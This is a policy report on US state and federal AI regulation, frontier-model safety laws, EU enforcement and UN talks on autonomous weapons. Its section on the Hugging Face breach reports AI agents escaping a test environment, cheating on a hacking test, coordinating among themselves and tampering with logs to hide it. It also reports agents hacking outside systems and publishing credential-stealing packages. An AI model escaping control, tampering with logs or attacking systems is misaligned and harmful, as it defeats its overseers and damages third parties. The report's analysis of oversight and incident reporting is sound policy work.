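A bill to amend the act failed in the 2025 regular session under pressure from the technology industry, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a report from a project that tracks state AI bills. In August 2025 legislators held a special session whose agenda included AI, and postponed the act to 30 June 2026. That October Polis convened a work group with members from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital. On 17 March 2026 the group unanimously proposed replacing the act.

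Meanwhile, xAI challenged the act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had also confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer while the replacement was pending.

Polis signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It had 45 sponsors from both parties, including Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had led the 2024 act. That act had nine sponsors, all Democrats. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's case could delay it.

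### What Colorado removed and what it kept

The table compares the main duties in the two laws.

| Duty in the 2024 law | Does the 2026 law require it? |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | No |
| Assess each system's impact every year and after major changes | No |
| Review each system every year for discrimination | No |
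| Report discrimination to the attorney general | No |
| Publish a summary of high-risk systems and how the company manages their risks | No |
| Tell people when they are interacting with an AI system | No, though the state's new chatbot law covers chatbots |
| Give companies that use a system documentation on its uses, data and limits | Yes, but without an account of tests for discrimination |
| Notify people before software influences a decision about them | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
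| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes, within 30 days, but the company must describe the software's role and need not give the main reasons |
| Let people correct wrong personal data | Yes |
| Offer human review of a decision | Yes, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Keep records for three years | Yes, enough to show compliance |

The new law also applies more narrowly. The old one covered software that helped make a decision and could change the outcome, while the new one covers software that actually affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. It no longer covers legal services, and it exempts most health-care providers and health insurers except when they make employment decisions. Its human review requirement is stricter in one respect, because the reviewer must be trained, be able to overrule the software, and look at the underlying evidence without simply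 accepting the software's answer.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about how to describe the change. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) stresses the loss of the duty to prevent discrimination. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes. That is fair for individuals, since someone refused a job or a loan gains an explanation and a chance of review. But Colorado did retreat on discrimination, because no company now has to compare outcomes across groups, which is how anyone would find discrimination like that in the hiring example.

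The duties that survived resemble the ones that won votes from both parties in Idaho and Illinois, chiefly notice and access to information. They are also the cheapest. The change therefore fits both the findings of Jacobson and colleagues and Downs's third stage, in which enthusiasm fades as people see what a solution would cost.

The legislature expected little enforcement work. It gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, companies generally have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

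Businesses are still pressing for more time. At an October 2026 hearing on the attorney general's draft rules, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

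### Similar bills in other states

Colorado's act was meant to be the first of several, but similar bills in other states failed or were narrowed. Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed one in March 2025. Connecticut's Senate passed one in both 2024 and 2025, but the House did not vote on it either time. Texas legislators began with a broad bill on high-risk systems, but the law they passed in 2025 prohibits only intentional discrimination, so an unequal effect is not enough to prove a violation. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

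Legislators still introduced many bills on automated decisions in 2025, but no state enacted a new stand-alone law. The bills failed when companies and governors considered what compliance would involve.

### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) singles out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, warning that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

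This criticism reflects a real trade-off. If the developer of COMPAS made it wrongly flag the same share of non-reoffenders in both groups, a flag would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in each. But the act required reasonable care, not equal results, and covered only effects that were already unlawful. The criticism also assumes that the original output is accurate. Amazon's tool predicted which applicants resembled past recruits, and marking down a woman for belonging to a women's chess club did not make it better at identifying who could do the job.

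The order used two main forms of pressure:

- It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and threatened the states that had them with the loss of some federal money for broadband.

It also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and data-centre infrastructure. Those exemptions formally limited only the proposed federal law, so they did not prevent the administration from opposing state laws on other subjects in court. In August 2026, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

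In July 2026, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state repealed it.

### Whether the order redirected the states

Brennen thinks the order may have influenced which subjects states chose in 2026, because they passed many laws on child safety and data centres and almost none on discrimination. He adds that the first two subjects would probably have drawn attention anyway.

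The timing supports the second view, at least for Colorado. The governor had doubts in May 2024, legislators postponed the act in August 2025, and the work group that wrote the replacement began in October, all before the order. Federal pressure and xAI's lawsuit may have made it harder to let the old law take effect in June 2026, but the state was already looking for a way to avoid that.

Chatbot legislation also began earlier, with the lawsuits of 2024 and the first state laws of 2025. The number of new data-centre laws barely changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Their focus shifted from tax breaks towards restrictions, but public anger over electricity bills is a more likely cause than an exemption in a federal order.

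The order does not seem to have steered states strongly, since Republican and Democratic states passed new consumer-protection laws on AI in insurance, pricing and professional licensing, which it did not exempt. The funding threat had no clear effect either. By July, states that had passed AI laws in 2026 stood to receive an average of $742 million in broadband money, compared with $921 million for those that had not, which might suggest that states with more to lose held back. But Brennen calculated that the pattern would reverse once California passed an AI law, as it did in September, with the averages becoming $874 million and $780 million.

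The order probably discouraged some legislators from pursuing new discrimination bills, and fewer states passed any AI law in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. But the order only weakly explains the decline of discrimination bills, which were already failing in 2025.

### What survived in narrower laws

States continue to regulate automated decisions one industry at a time. At least six laws passed in the first half of 2026 restrict how health insurers use AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska limited or regulated the use of AI to vary prices. This looks like subsystem shopping. A bill about insurers refusing care falls under consumer protection, which both parties can support, and existing insurance regulators can enforce it.

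These laws only partly address algorithmic discrimination. A limit on automated refusals can help every patient without showing whether the software refuses one group more often than another. Colorado's 2021 insurance law addresses discrimination directly and remains in force. Insurers subject to that law are treated as complying with the 2026 law in their insurance business.

California instead regulates automated decisions under its privacy law. Its rules take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's, but apply only to businesses that the privacy law covers, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

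### What civil-rights law already covers

Discrimination in hiring, housing and lending was illegal long before companies used AI to help make these decisions. Since 1971 the US Supreme Court has interpreted the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to prohibit some hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group even if the employer did not intend it. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to pursue a discrimination case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act the same year to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

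Colorado's 2026 law leaves the state's anti-discrimination act in force and clarifies how that act applies to software. Courts must decide how much of the blame belongs to the developer and how much to the company using the software. The developer is liable only if that company used the product as intended. A company cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that it followed the new law's disclosure rules or that software influenced the decision. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says this change calls for an immediate review of contracts with AI suppliers.

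Opponents of the 2024 act could therefore argue that it duplicated existing rights, but rejected applicants have difficulty getting the evidence to enforce those rights. Under the new law, an applicant can learn that software played a part, who made it and what kinds of personal data it used, but not how often it rejects women. The new law also gives individuals no right to sue, so she can sue only under other laws. The 2024 act would not have given her access to the rejection rate either, because impact assessments were exempt from public-records requests. But it would have required the employer to check for discrimination every year and allowed the attorney general to demand the results.

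Federal agencies are less likely to fill the gap than they once were. In April 2025 Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent, the kind that biased software is most likely to produce.

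## Catastrophic risks from frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California, New York and Illinois have laws on them that deal mainly with rare disasters and define those disasters in almost the same words. The law firm summary Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

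- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that a model commits without supervision;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

This bar is much lower than the one in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, where a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths. Even so, supporters of these laws have had no equivalent of the parents who testified about chatbots, and have relied mostly on forecasts, laboratory tests and expert warnings.

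### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it too.

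Governments responded within months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their most powerful models and safety test results to the government. In November the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged in a joint declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.

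Attention then faded. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Paris summit a few weeks later had "Action" in its name instead of "Safety", and the US and UK governments declined to sign its statement. State officials also gave the subject little attention, and none of the 18 state committee reports from this period mentions AI pursuing its own goals. This resembles the decline in Downs's cycle, but a change of government explains the federal decline at least as well as public boredom does.

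### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire independent auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and allowed the attorney general to sue them.

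OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it targeted models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

Newsom then convened a group of researchers, who reported in June 2025, and in September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it, as he had SB 1047, but it mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require a shutdown mechanism or an audit, and it does not stop a company from releasing a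 model.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. A month later, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's monthly update, already included the expected changes in its description of the act. The 2026 amendment removed the prohibition, brought the text close to California's and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

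Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
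| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which probably leaves fewer than a dozen American companies. Connecticut adopted only the protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers and does not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits, Brennen reports.

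California and New York each passed a companion-chatbot law and a frontier law in 2025, but chatbot laws have since spread to many more states. In the first half of 2026, 14 states passed chatbot laws, while a handful introduced frontier bills and only Illinois passed one. States can copy a frontier law as easily as a chatbot law, so ease of copying does not explain the difference.

One possible reason is that other states gain little by copying these laws, since a safety framework that a developer publishes for California is available to everyone. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, and lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A state gains more from a chatbot law, which lets its attorney general sue over harm to children in the state. The Trump administration has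 also opposed state frontier laws, and its December 2025 executive order did not protect them as it did child safety laws.

The small number of laws therefore makes catastrophic risks look more neglected than they are. Three laws cover most of the relevant companies, whereas three state chatbot laws would leave most families in states without one.

### Federal limits on new models

The federal government returned to the subject in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls Mythos the first model to "trigger panic". The evidence was a demonstration of what the model could do, and no disaster had occurred, so the case is closer to Kingdon's statistics and indicators than to a focusing event.

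Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The draft had said 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, were to build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify.

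The order is voluntary, but the administration soon did more than ask for access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in late June that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and was approving access customer by customer. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that two people told CNBC in July that the White House was dictating who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

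In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework called for by the June order but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

Perhaps the strictest action any American government took on frontier models in 2026 was to delay a product launch. Most counts of regulatory attention would miss it because it involved no bill, hearing or published rule.

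### Competing bills in Congress

Congress has considered both restricting AI regulation and adding to it. In 2025 Republican senators tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who also wrote the GUARD Act on chatbots, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them.

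Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine's main objection is that the bill would ban existing AI, which would be true if the precursor traits describe products already on sale. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a priority for the next Congress.

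None of these bills has become law. Pritzker blamed members of Congress and the president who are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### The agents that hacked Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a hacking test with some safeguards lowered, and they escaped in order to cheat on it, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

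Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, later described the scale of the attack to senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that act on their own. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some spent days hiding their cheating, for instance by interfering with logs. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems.

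Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In Anthropic's case the model attacked three organisations.

These incidents are a good test of whether focusing events drive attention. They were sudden and widely reported, and they turned a forecast, that a model might evade its developer's control, into something that had happened. But they did modest damage and hurt no one physically. Officials reacted as follows:

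- By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic that asked for explanations and called for hearings, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- On 9 September Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. He set 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026) reports.
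- On 18 September Newsom signed an order that cited agents hacking other companies and told state agencies to recommend tougher laws.
- On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks".
- In October the European Commission sent both companies formal requests for information.
- On 18 November California published its recommendations.

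This is a lot of activity in four months, and it came from both parties.

At the September hearing, Hawley proposed holding developers to the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor, recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause injury or damage critical infrastructure. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which censors the internet, would let rogue agents run loose. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) suggests that both parties are concerned but have not agreed on a bill.

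### An old solution finds a new problem

The best evidence for the focusing-event theory comes from California. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on auditors stationed inside laboratories, a verified "kill switch" and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. In Kingdon's terms, the hacks created a problem to which policymakers could attach a solution that had been available since 2024.

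The November recommendations go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature would have to enact most of these measures, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

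The hacks may explain only part of regulators' attention, which was already rising. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously in May (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Trump signed his order in June, so three state laws and a change in federal policy came before the public knew about any hack. Newsom's order also cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and calls from company leaders to slow development. Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

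It is also too early to know whether the attention will lead to laws. Most state legislatures had finished their sessions by July, and New York passed the first chatbot law more than a year after Sewell Setzer's death, so the 2027 sessions will be a fairer test.

### Incidents that officials may never hear about

A focusing event needs publicity, and in these cases much of it came from the companies. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the law often does not cover hacks of this kind. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard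 for a company to judge.

The institute recommends that California require companies to report a few observable events whether or not anyone is harmed, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack. Companies would also have to report near misses. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also worried that nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

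OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Union's AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. If the institute is right, regulators' attention to this risk depends partly on companies' willingness to report incidents that could embarrass them.

### The European Union's new powers

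The EU is the only large jurisdiction with binding rules on frontier models across its whole market. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

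The first test of the EU's AI rules came almost at once, with a Commission inquiry that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

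The Act's research exemption could be a legal obstacle, because both companies' agents escaped during testing. Another could be that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part.

The second problem is the Act's definition of a serious incident. Legislators designed the Act for products with a specific purpose. They added the section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but did not rewrite the definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a hack that steals code might not count. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but companies and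 courts do not have to follow them.

The EU's rules are stronger than any American state's. Drafters in both places mostly had physical harm in mind, but the first real incidents were computer break-ins.

### Lobbying on both sides

The industry was largely united against SB 1047 but has since divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Companies have fought hardest against liability and government approval before release, and least against publishing documents that many of them already wrote voluntarily. The Illinois bill is an exception to this pattern, because the two companies supported it even though its audits will cost money and expose companies to outside criticism.

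The main opposition to state laws now comes from groups that want a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements raise costs and create legal uncertainty (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). That complaint is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for frontier law, where three states have nearly the same text. All three also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, although Illinois would require that standard to include audits.

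Both sides have also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups campaign on AI policy as a whole, so these sums cover more than frontier rules.

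### Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies

Critics have argued since 2023 that AI companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which impresses investors and customers. Rules designed for extreme dangers can also protect large companies from competition, because a licence or a safety department costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs OpenAI. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, suggested to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. Critics also say that extreme scenarios draw attention away from present harms, though whether they do depends on news coverage as much as on lobbying.

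The companies' behaviour after the hacks gives the critics some support. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its disclosure to argue that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses first. Altman told senators in 2023 that he feared the industry could do serious harm, but in 2026 he declined to testify about harm OpenAI had done.

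But commercial interest does not explain who gives the warnings. Bengio works at a university, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The companies also opposed the strictest rules legislators proposed. OpenAI, Google and Meta all lobbied against SB 1047, although it was a good opportunity to use regulation to keep out rivals. The laws that did pass place their main burdens on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they do little to keep start-ups out.

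Hugging Face, the victim, also drew a lesson that suited its business, which is hosting open models. Its head, Clem Delangue, responded that safety would come from openness and broad access to AI. Almost everyone with expert knowledge of frontier models has a stake in how governments regulate them. The self-interest argument is therefore a good reason to examine a particular rule, such as a licence that only a few companies could afford, but a poor reason to dismiss the risk, especially after 2026, when the evidence came to include server logs as well as predictions.

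## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Like the people who warned of catastrophe from frontier models, campaigners against autonomous weapons began by warning of a danger that did not yet exist. The organisations that could have brought the issue to the UN ignored them for about eight years, then took up the cause within months. Governments have discussed the weapons at the UN every year since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rules.

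### From science fiction to a campaign

In 2004 a handful of academics, who came to call themselves the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, began warning about weapons that could choose their own targets. Charli Carpenter writes on Duck of Minerva that in 2009 many senior staff at the main disarmament organisations were bemused by the issue. They replied that civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats and that nobody had yet deployed such weapons. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," one of them said. In spring 2011 no non-governmental organisation had the subject formally on its agenda.

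Late that year the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, spoke about the ethical problems of autonomous weapons in a keynote address. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots. Thirty organisations sent people to a London conference in April 2013, just before the campaign's launch.

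Carpenter attributes the change to agenda vetting, since the smaller groups acted only after the best-connected ones had. A reader of the post suggested two other causes, the heavy news coverage of drone strikes and the success of the campaign against cluster munitions, which had left activists free to take up a new issue. Carpenter replied that drones have human operators and are a separate issue, but that the connection people saw between the two helped autonomous weapons gain attention.

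Vetting explains why other organisations took up the issue better than it explains why Human Rights Watch did. Nine organisations joined within a month of one report, which is hard to attribute to drone coverage that had been building for years. But Human Rights Watch had to decide before they did, and publicity about drones may well have influenced its decision.

### Thirteen years of talks

The campaign focused on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. States add a protocol to it for each kind of weapon, and there are now five. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, which gave campaigners a precedent for acting early. The Convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement by the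 Netherlands' disarmament ambassador, calls the inclusion of those powers an important difference from some other weapons treaties.

The parties reacted quickly at first. In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, and they held one in each of the next three years. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can join and which can make recommendations. Acheson reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017) that most states at the group's first session, in 2017, already thought a legally binding agreement was the best option.

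In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which are not binding and do not ban any weapons. The group affirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

Review conferences, which the parties hold every five years or so, can decide to open treaty negotiations. The December 2021 conference did not, and the experts continued their talks with ten days of meetings in 2022. The proposals they considered ranged from a treaty to the view that no further legal measures were needed, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

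In November 2023, the parties got around the disagreement by telling the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reproduced in CCW 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted opposite outcomes could work on the same draft. In 2024, Pakistan submitted elements of a legal instrument, while ten states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, submitted competing draft articles based on the existing law of war (Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

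The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined the proposals into one "rolling text", which delegations revised over two and a half years, with ten days of formal meetings a year. The annual meeting of all the parties in November 2025 was planned for three days but took place in one, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* reports that it lasted 31 minutes.

### The September 2026 text

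The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to the parties the following week. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records governments' reactions. The report describes what an autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law, and lists measures to reduce risks. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result".

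Supporters of a treaty were less happy. Brazil complained that the final version diluted the prohibitions and dropped all of the earlier drafts' references to weapons being reliable and predictable and to their use being traceable. Mexico regretted the lack of firmer provisions on bias. Austria said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute blamed the United States and Russia for watering the text down, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

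The group did settle a dispute over definitions that had run since its first year. The US government's *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) argued for identifying the weapons' characteristics instead of negotiating a definition. The wording mattered because a broad definition would include guns that warships have carried for decades, which detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, while a narrow one could exclude every existing weapon. In 2018 China proposed a list of characteristics that included being impossible to switch off once started, a feature few armies would want.

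The December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The ship's gun probably fits that description. States can accept this because a weapon that fits the description will not necessarily be prohibited.

The wording also excludes any weapon for which an officer approves each target that a program suggests, however little time the officer spends on it. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, makes this distinction about systems used in Ukraine and the Middle East. The UN talks therefore cover only part of the military AI now in use.

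### Votes in the General Assembly

In 2023 Austria and other supporters of new rules also turned to the UN General Assembly, where every member state can vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but the votes show how many governments support an idea.

| Adopted | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
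| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views. His 2024 report, which WFUNA (2025) reprints in a guide for student conferences, is 179 pages long and consists mostly of their replies. The second resolution set up two days of consultations in New York, and the third called on the experts in Geneva to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

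Support for a treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest. The United States opposed a binding agreement but could still vote for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions because neither committed anyone to negotiate one. Its vote against the 2025 resolution is a clearer sign of a change in policy.

### A treaty, guidelines or existing law

Governments disagree about what form any rules should take. Those that want a treaty mostly favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

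Supporters of a treaty argue that the law of war was written for people who make decisions on the spot. Suppose an army sends out a drone to attack any vehicle that matches the profile of a rocket launcher. The law forbids attacks on civilians, but it does not specify how long the drone may search, how often it may mistake a farm lorry for a launcher, or who is responsible when it does. The ICRC considers existing law insufficient to address these risks. Austria said in September that without common rules, countries would interpret the law differently.

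The United States favours guidelines without legal force. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, it argued that states could adopt and update such guidelines faster than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), US officials that year proposed a declaration of best practices instead of a treaty, which they feared would hold back life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it.

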